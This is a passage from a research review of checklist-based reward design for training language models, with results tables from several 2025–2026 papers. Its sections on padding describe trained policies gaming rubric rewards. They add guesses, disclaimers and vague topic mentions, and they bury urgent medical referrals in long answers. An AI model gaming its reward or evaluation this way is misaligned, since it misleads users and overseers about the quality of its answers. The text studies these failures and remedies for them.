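| Grounding and rubric | 0.63 | 24.5 | 0.60 | 21.5 |
| Combined | 0.65 | 27.4 | 0.56 | 17.0 |
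| Rubric only | 0.71 | 38.2 | 0.69 | 35.7 |

On Qwen, the proxy reward now appears to raise coverage from 0.48 to 0.55, less than the combined reward does. On FACTS Grounding alone, however, coverage and sentence count fell slightly under the proxy.

Even this modest gain depends on which model judges coverage. Wang and colleagues averaged the verdicts of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS, which usually agreed fairly well. But on the biographies with a source article, Gemini scored the untrained Qwen model's coverage at 0.82, while GPT-OSS scored the same answers at 0.36. Across the three benchmarks, the proxy raises coverage only from 0.579 to 0.584 when Gemini is the sole judge, but from 0.39 to 0.51 when GPT-OSS is. The combined reward beats the proxy with either judge, reaching 0.69 with Gemini and 0.62 with GPT-OSS.

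### Better choices or just longer answers?

On Qwen, the combined reward produced longer answers than the proxy did, and a longer answer has more chances to mention a required point. Evidence that a rubric separates information from padding should come from a policy that covers more required points without writing longer answers.

The Qwen results on LongFact don't show that question-specific checklists separate information from padding. Compared with the untrained model, the proxy policy wrote 21% more factual sentences and had 17% higher coverage, while the combined policy wrote 42% more and had 29% higher coverage. Coverage per sentence was no better under the combined reward, so the rubric may simply have encouraged longer answers.

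The DeepSeek results are stronger evidence. With the grounding-and-rubric reward, its answers on FACTS Grounding went from 18.4 factual sentences to 16.5, while coverage rose from 0.62 to 0.73. The policy included more of the required points in fewer sentences, which would be unlikely if the reward only encouraged length. Across all three benchmarks in the table above, the number of sentences hardly changed while coverage rose from 0.47 to 0.60.

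On LongFact, however, the same DeepSeek policy wrote fewer sentences and covered less. FACTS Grounding supplies a document that contains the answer, whereas LongFact requires the policy to recall facts. Rubrics may therefore be better at teaching a policy to select required information from a text than to recall it.

### Problems with the comparison

The proxy baseline differs from Chen and colleagues' reward in three ways. It gives detail a weight of 0.1, the setting at which they saw reward hacking return. It replaces factual precision with all-or-nothing grounding, which removes one incentive to pad. It also counts sentences instead of claims. The experiment therefore compares rubrics with one set of proxies, but not with the best version of the three-part factuality reward.

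The weights also favour the rubric. Under the proxy reward, going from 10 supported sentences to 20 adds about 0.065, while the first unsupported sentence subtracts 1. Under the combined reward, going from half the required points to all of them adds 0.16, while the first unsupported sentence subtracts 0.5. Relative to the penalty, the combined reward gives about five times as much for these additions. Some of its advantage may therefore come from rewarding content of any kind more. A fairer test would give the proxies and the rubric equal influence on the total reward.

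Coverage was also the reward and the measure of success. The test questions were new, but Wang and colleagues built the rubrics for them by the same method as in training and gave the judge the same instructions. A policy could learn what these rubric writers tend to include, or which phrasings the judge accepts, without becoming more useful to a person. CL-bench doesn't rule this out because it also scores answers by checklist.

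Creative writing is the only test without a checklist. In that test, the rubric-only policies won more comparisons than the untrained models, but both models won fewer than their untrained versions when trained with the rubric and grounding but without the relevance term. No people judged coverage in any of the tests.

Some of the figures for DeepSeek also conflict. When we average the individual benchmark results for the proxy policy, we get the main table's figures for the grounding-only policy, and vice versa. The labels are probably swapped in one of the two places. If the error is in the main table, the proxy's coverage was 0.163 rather than 0.223. If it is in the benchmark results, its coverage without the fourth benchmark was 0.29 rather than 0.21. Both policies covered far less than the untrained model, so the conclusion holds either way.

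The combined policy's benchmark results don't match the main table either, averaging 45.1% for grounding and 0.436 for coverage, compared with 38.2% and 0.461 in the table. In the discussion, Wang and colleagues say the proxy lowered DeepSeek's creative-writing win rate from 3.1% to 0.8%, while the main table gives 4.6% and 2.4%. The main table is the best single summary, but small differences between the DeepSeek policies mean little.

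The paper also describes the reported coverage as gated by grounding, which would normally mean that an answer with an unsupported sentence scores 0. The coverage can't have been calculated that way, because only 9.7% of the rubric-only Qwen policy's answers were fully grounded. Its coverage under that rule could not have exceeded 0.097, but the table gives 0.546.

### Checklists from what the model already knows

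A required point is a poor training target if the policy hasn't learned it, because the policy may guess. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by building each checklist from true claims in the base model's own answers. The method, KLCF, samples eight answers to each question, extracts the claims and checks them against a copy of Wikipedia. Another model then removes duplicates and keeps only the claims essential to the question. For the paper's 14-billion-parameter model, this reduced an average of 38 true claims per question to a checklist of 11.

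During training, the factual part of the reward has three terms. The first is the share of checklist items that the answer includes, and the second is the share of attempted items that it gets right. The third is the average score from a model trained to recognise true claims, which also covers statements outside the checklist. The reward also includes a small bonus for general quality and a penalty for answers longer than 850 tokens.

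Li and colleagues compared KLCF with two other rewards, one for precision alone and one for both precision and the number of claims. They trained the same 14-billion-parameter model separately with each reward. To measure win rates, they had GPT-4.1 judge each trained model's answers against the starting model's.

| Reward | LongWiki F1@32 | LongFact F1@64 | LongFact win rate | Factory F1@64 | Factory win rate |
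|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.494 | 0.507 | – | 0.175 | – |
| Precision | 0.510 | 0.504 | 29.6% | 0.184 | 30.2% |
| Precision and claim count | 0.610 | 0.685 | 70.3% | 0.247 | 61.5% |
| KLCF | 0.651 | 0.692 | 79.3% | 0.242 | 66.5% |

These results are good evidence for using a claim count as a proxy. Adding one to the precision reward produced most of KLCF's gain on every measure, and a slightly higher F1@64 than KLCF on Factory. But F1@K favours a claim count because it rewards supported claims whether or not they are relevant. KLCF's win rates, which don't depend on a count, were higher than the claim-count reward's by nine points on LongFact and five on Factory. KLCF also includes the quality bonus and the model that recognises true claims, so the checklist may not be responsible for that difference.

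The checklist's contribution is clearer in a separate set of runs that started from the base model, with win rates measured against that model.

| Factual reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| Truth score only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| Checklist and truth score | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |

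When the truth score was the only reward, the policy became accurate but terse. Adding the checklist prevented that loss of detail, but the checklist alone did not improve precision, much as Wang and colleagues found with their rubric-only reward. Recall here means the capped count from F1@K, not the share of required points.

A checklist drawn from the model's own knowledge can also omit the most important point. If none of the eight sampled answers explained why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell, the checklist would omit the cause. The padded answer could then get full recall by stating the date and any background facts on the list. Li and colleagues accept this limit because they want to train the policy to express knowledge already in the model, not to add new facts.

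The paper also includes two answers to "Who is lawyer Amal Clooney?" The trained model's answer is much longer and, according to the paper, contains more verifiable detail and fewer errors overall. But it has general passages on her legacy and the challenges she faces, which seem unnecessary for a question about who she is. During training, total response length rose from about 100 to 700 tokens, still below the point where the length penalty begins, so the penalty did little to discourage such passages.

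Preparing the checklists and reward models took about 20 hours, but Li and colleagues could reuse them. During training, computing the KLCF reward took 127 seconds per step, while checking each claim with searches took 1,056. A checklist reward can therefore be faster to compute than a count of supported claims that requires a search for evidence at every step.

### Checklists from web pages

*Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds checklists from the sources that the policy itself reads. Its system, RioRAG, searches the web for each question. A model extracts the relevant key points from every page, and the system merges them into one checklist. RioRAG rewards an answer for the share of the checklist it covers and reduces the reward if the answer is long.

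An answer of l tokens keeps its full score s up to a threshold l₀. Beyond that, its reward is

s × exp(−k((l − l₀)/τ)ᵐ),

where k, τ and m control how quickly the reward falls. If k and m are both 1, for example, an answer that exceeds the threshold by τ tokens keeps 37% of its score. The reduction doesn't apply to the reasoning that comes before the answer.

The table shows LongFact results for RioRAG and three altered versions. Fact recall measures how many of the reference answer's facts the response contains, and density is the number of facts relative to length.

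| Version | Fact recall | Density |
|---|---|---|
| RioRAG | 72.8 | 138.8 |
| No reduction for length | 56.2 | 91.3 |
| One overall score from a 32-billion-parameter judge | 54.7 | 97.2 |
| Checklist built from whole pages, without extracting key points first | 37.0 | 77.3 |

The checklist reward did better than a judge's single overall score, which supports the idea that a policy learns more from specific points than from a general verdict. The result also depended on how the system built the checklist. Recall fell by nearly half when the merging step used whole web pages instead of extracted points.

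Removing the length control lowered density, as expected, but it also lowered recall by 16.6 points, which is surprising because longer answers normally have room for more facts. Wang, Ren and colleagues call the policy's long answers reward hacking, but they also report that the reward barely changed as the answers grew. With no penalty on length, the policy may instead have drifted towards longer answers and left out required facts.

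KLCF and RioRAG apply the same length threshold regardless of how many points a question needs. Voorhees's length allowance grew with the number of listed facts in a response, so a long answer lost credit only if it used the extra space for other material. None of the three training rewards includes such an allowance.

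## Can a model pad its way through a checklist?

A model can raise its checklist score by padding. Most checklist items test whether an answer contains something, so an answer that mentions everything plausible satisfies more items than a focused one, and the irrelevant additions usually don't lower its score. This fault is milder than an inflated claim count, though, because padding only helps when some of it matches a listed point.

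### Presence and absence items

A presence item gives credit for something the answer contains, such as a statement that the bridge's deck was too flexible, and an absence item gives credit for leaving something out, such as a false cause.

A policy that hasn't learned why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell could list poor steel, weak foundations, corrosion, heavy traffic, a flexible deck and self-reinforcing twisting as causes. A checklist that only checks whether the correct points are present would give this answer credit for the last two causes and deduct nothing for the four false ones.

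If a checklist has M equally weighted presence items, adding a statement with probability q of satisfying a new item raises the expected score by q/M. A model therefore gains by including any guess with a chance above zero. The three-part factuality reward is stricter, because an unlikely guess usually lowers its precision term.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight checklists give to presence and absence items. They had a language model classify 12,956 items from 500 prompts in RubricHub, a collection of checklists written by other models. Presence items carried 90.2% of the weight and absence items 8.6%. The imbalance was smaller in HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with checklists written by physicians, where the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. They point out that a writer can list the facts an answer should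 contain, but can hardly list every way it could mislead or stray off topic.

### What happened in training

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results.

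The weak judge made padding easier because it accepted near misses. Early in the medical run, all three panel members rejected 39% of the items the weak judge newly marked as satisfied. By the end, that share had risen to 65%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a fifth of the wrongly credited cases across all runs, the judge accepted a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

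A better judge did not solve the whole problem. For the medical policy trained with the stronger judge, the panel used the checklists to compare its answers with the untrained model's, and preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models compared the answers without a checklist, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. (The paper's table of verdicts, which leaves out ties, works out at 86.3% and 82.2%.)

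The panel also rated the answers on a seven-point scale, without a checklist. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

| What the item asks for | Share of weight | Satisfied, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| A specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% → 33.7% |
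| A list of several things | 17.9% | 28.0% → 46.1% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% → 58.4% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% → 60.4% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% → 59.9% |
| All presence items | 90.2% | 27.6% → 42.5% |
| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% → 39.1% |
| No unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% → 53.0% |
| All absence items | 8.6% | 51.6% → 49.6% |

Disclaimers and topic mentions, which take little knowledge to write, improved far more than specific facts did.

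For a given prompt, answers from later in training tended to be longer and to satisfy more presence items, with a correlation of 0.53. Absence items showed no such link. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational and don't claim that the presence items made the answers longer. Showing causation would require more training runs with different weights or more penalties, and they ran each setting only once.

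The instructions for the comparison without a checklist may also have favoured the untrained model, because judges had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but no people compared the answers, so it isn't clear that readers would agree.

The effect was weaker on HealthBench prompts, where answers grew from 2,067 characters to 3,444. When ties are excluded, the judges without a checklist preferred the untrained model on 57% of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's better balance of items, but the difference more likely comes from the prompts, because the policy never trained on HealthBench's checklists and these judges didn't see them.

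### Why this is milder than inflating a count, and still a failure

A checklist score has a maximum, unlike a count of supported claims. Adding text raises the score only if the text matches a missing point, so an answer that already covers every point gains nothing from more text.

The policy trained by Mahmoud and colleagues learned to include more of the specific facts on the checklists, and even the judges without a checklist found its answers more complete. A reader who searched these longer answers would find more of what they needed.

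However, the limit on a checklist score does little to prevent padding when the policy is far from reaching it. These checklists had about 26 items each, and the trained policy still missed more than half of the total weight, so it could keep raising its score by adding guesses. Answers that satisfied more presence items also contained more incorrect claims, although the error rate per claim hardly changed.

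Padding can also make up for a missing essential point. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an experiment that scored Qwen3-4B's medical answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness was the score on separate criteria from physicians, which mostly test whether the answer gets the main decision right. Checklist training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

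The researchers traced the problem to the reward by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The table shows how many points each edit added to or took from the reward. In the ordinary checklist, each item adds to the score separately. In the grouped version, related items count only if the answer satisfies all of them. The last version also gives each group a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer does something such as delay urgent care.

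| Edit | Ordinary checklist | Grouped items | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

The ordinary checklist barely distinguished deleting the most important advice from paraphrasing the answer, which changed each reward by about one point. A policy that deleted this advice and named one more item would have a net gain of about six points.

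Judges without a checklist preferred the trained policy in creative writing and dialogue, so the harm did not occur in every domain. In science, the result depended almost entirely on the judge, with one preferring the untrained model in about 1% of comparisons and another in 90%.

### Making irrelevant text lower the score

The most direct remedy is to add absence items that penalise errors and irrelevance, but a single item has little effect in a long checklist. If a checklist has 26 equally weighted items and one of them forbids irrelevant material, failing it lowers the score by about 4% of the total. Two lucky guesses that satisfy other items more than make up for that, and once the answer has failed the item, further padding brings no further penalty.

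Grouping items makes this compensation harder. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, grouping the same items recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. With rewritten groups and failure clauses, appropriateness reached 36.8 and coverage 35.0, both higher than with the ordinary checklist, but appropriateness was still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Shortening the trained policy's answers by 42% left appropriateness unchanged, so a length limit would not have fixed the problem.

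Adding a separate grounding term to the reward addresses false padding. When Wang and colleagues combined one with a checklist, their policies did not write the very long answers that training on the checklist alone had produced. But accurate padding, such as a true sentence about the bridge's designer, still passes.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, use a reward called FORK to penalise irrelevant text as well as errors.

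1. A model splits the answer into units of about one sentence, leaving out greetings and headings.
2. A judge matches the units to the checklist. Each checklist item has one point of credit, which the matching units share equally, so repeating a fact adds no credit.
3. A unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets.
4. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and factually correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of this precision and the checklist score.

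Suppose the judge counts all three sentences of the short, complete bridge answer as necessary. Precision, coverage and the reward are then all 1. If the policy adds the nine irrelevant sentences from the padded answer, coverage stays at 1 but precision falls to 3/12. With precision and coverage weighted equally, the reward drops to 0.40.

Ryu and colleagues used the same base model and much of the same data as Mahmoud and colleagues. In medicine, the policy trained only on coverage won 10.6% of comparisons with the untrained model, while the FORK policy won 68.0%. On HealthBench, the figures were 22.1% and 74.1%. FORK answers covered about as much of the checklists in less than half the length. FORK also had higher precision than both ordinary checklists with two general items against errors and unnecessary content and checklists that put extra weight on absence items.

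The win rates come from the same judging instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues used, although the FORK policy also beat the untrained model under other instructions. The weakest step is deciding what is necessary. The cheaper models that Ryu and colleagues considered as training judges agreed only moderately with stronger models on this. Omissions from the checklist also do more harm under FORK than under a coverage reward, because FORK treats a useful sentence that matches no checklist item as padding and discourages it, while a coverage reward ignores it.

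### Changing the checklist during training

A fixed checklist lets a policy learn one trick and use it at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by removing a random share of the items from the reward at each step. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining items, so GRPO can still compare them.

Suppose one response beats its group by four points on a single heavily weighted item, and another beats the group by one point on each of four items. If each item has a 50% chance of being removed, both responses lead by two points on average. But the first loses its whole lead half the time, and the second only one time in 16, so training reinforces the second more steadily. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

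They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the policy on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Items dropped | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
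| HealthBench-Hard | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| ResearchQA | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline late in training but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the items dropped. On the medical task, dropping 60% of the items did slightly worse than dropping none. On both benchmarks, the peak score without dropout was higher than the average score later in training with dropout, so a designer with access to the stronger judge might do better to skip dropout and stop training early.

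These scores are weak evidence about padding, because the stronger judge also used checklists and irrelevant text would seldom have lowered the scores it gave. However, Yang and colleagues report that late in science training without dropout, every response reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Responses stayed more varied with dropout, but this random removal only makes any single trick less reliable and doesn't penalize filler.

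Designers can also revise the checklist as the policy changes. OnlineRubrics, a method that Ryu and colleagues tested, adds items at each step after comparing the current policy's answers with those of a control policy. If the policy starts adding needless disclaimers, a new item can penalise them. In the same tests, FORK achieved higher precision than OnlineRubrics without revising anything.

Revising the checklist during training may not control length either. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses grew without limit when the researchers removed the length penalty from a reward that used evolving checklists. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn that updating the policy and its checklist together can create feedback loops and let the criteria drift.

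### How HealthBench adjusts for length

According to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI now corrects HealthBench scores for length because longer answers have more opportunities to satisfy positive items. Developers could otherwise raise scores by making answers longer without making them more useful.

OpenAI estimated the effect of length on scores by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its original score. For each additional 500 characters, HealthBench deducts 2.99 points out of 100, HealthBench Hard deducts 3.92, and HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians, deducts 1.47. Shorter answers gain points at the same rates.

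| Model | Average characters | Original HealthBench score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

The length adjustment moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last. Researchers outside OpenAI also use it, and *InclusionMed* (2026) reports length-adjusted scores for HealthBench Professional.

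The same correction would remove most of the HealthBench gain in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. Their medical policy's score rose from 21.2 to 30.8. At OpenAI's rate, the adjusted scores would be about 20.8 and 22.2, so the gain would shrink from 9.6 points to 1.4. This is a rough estimate, because OpenAI fitted the rate to its own models and uses an updated version of the benchmark.

For HealthBench Consensus, which uses the physician-consensus criteria, the deduction is only 0.20 points. Length may matter less when the items concern the main decision, but all five models already score above 94 on this test, which leaves little room for longer answers to raise the score.

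The length adjustment suits a benchmark better than a reward. It would add about 12 points to an empty answer's HealthBench score, and a policy trained on the adjusted score could learn to exploit that bonus, as with other length penalties.

### Who decides what a question requires?

Every remedy that relies on a checklist depends on what the checklist's writer included. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, the same judge scored the same answers with both sets of HealthBench criteria, and training appeared to help under one set and do serious harm under the other.

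Agreement between graders doesn't show which list is right. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel members matched human experts about as well as experts match one another when judging whether an answer satisfied a given item. Experts can agree on that and still disagree about whether the item belongs on the list, as the assessors of TREC's definition questions often did.

Checklist writers can also fail to allow for questions that have no definite answer. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests model-written checklists on questions that the available evidence can't settle. In one example, an answer that asserted a probability of 0.0% scored 64 points more than an honest answer. The checklist rewarded definite content, so admitting uncertainty looked like an omission.

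Other questions have several good answers. Someone who asks how to use less electricity at home might need one practical plan, not every possible tip. If a checklist has separate items for LED bulbs, a lower thermostat and unplugging idle devices, a well-explained plan based on one of them scores lower than a list that names all three. Checklist writers can avoid this by combining the alternatives into one item. Under the grading instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues used, an answer needs to include only one of the examples that an item gives after "such as". Combining alternatives works for interchangeable details, but not as well when two good answers take entirely different approaches.

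Readers also differ in what they already know. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), HealthBench's themes include response depth and communication suited to the reader's expertise. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical cases, labels 1,496 cases as meant for professionals and 1,004 for lay readers. Such labels let a checklist writer require a dosage calculation for a doctor and a plain warning for a parent. But many prompts don't show who is asking, so a policy can satisfy more items by writing for both readers. Each reader then has to get through an explanation meant for the other.
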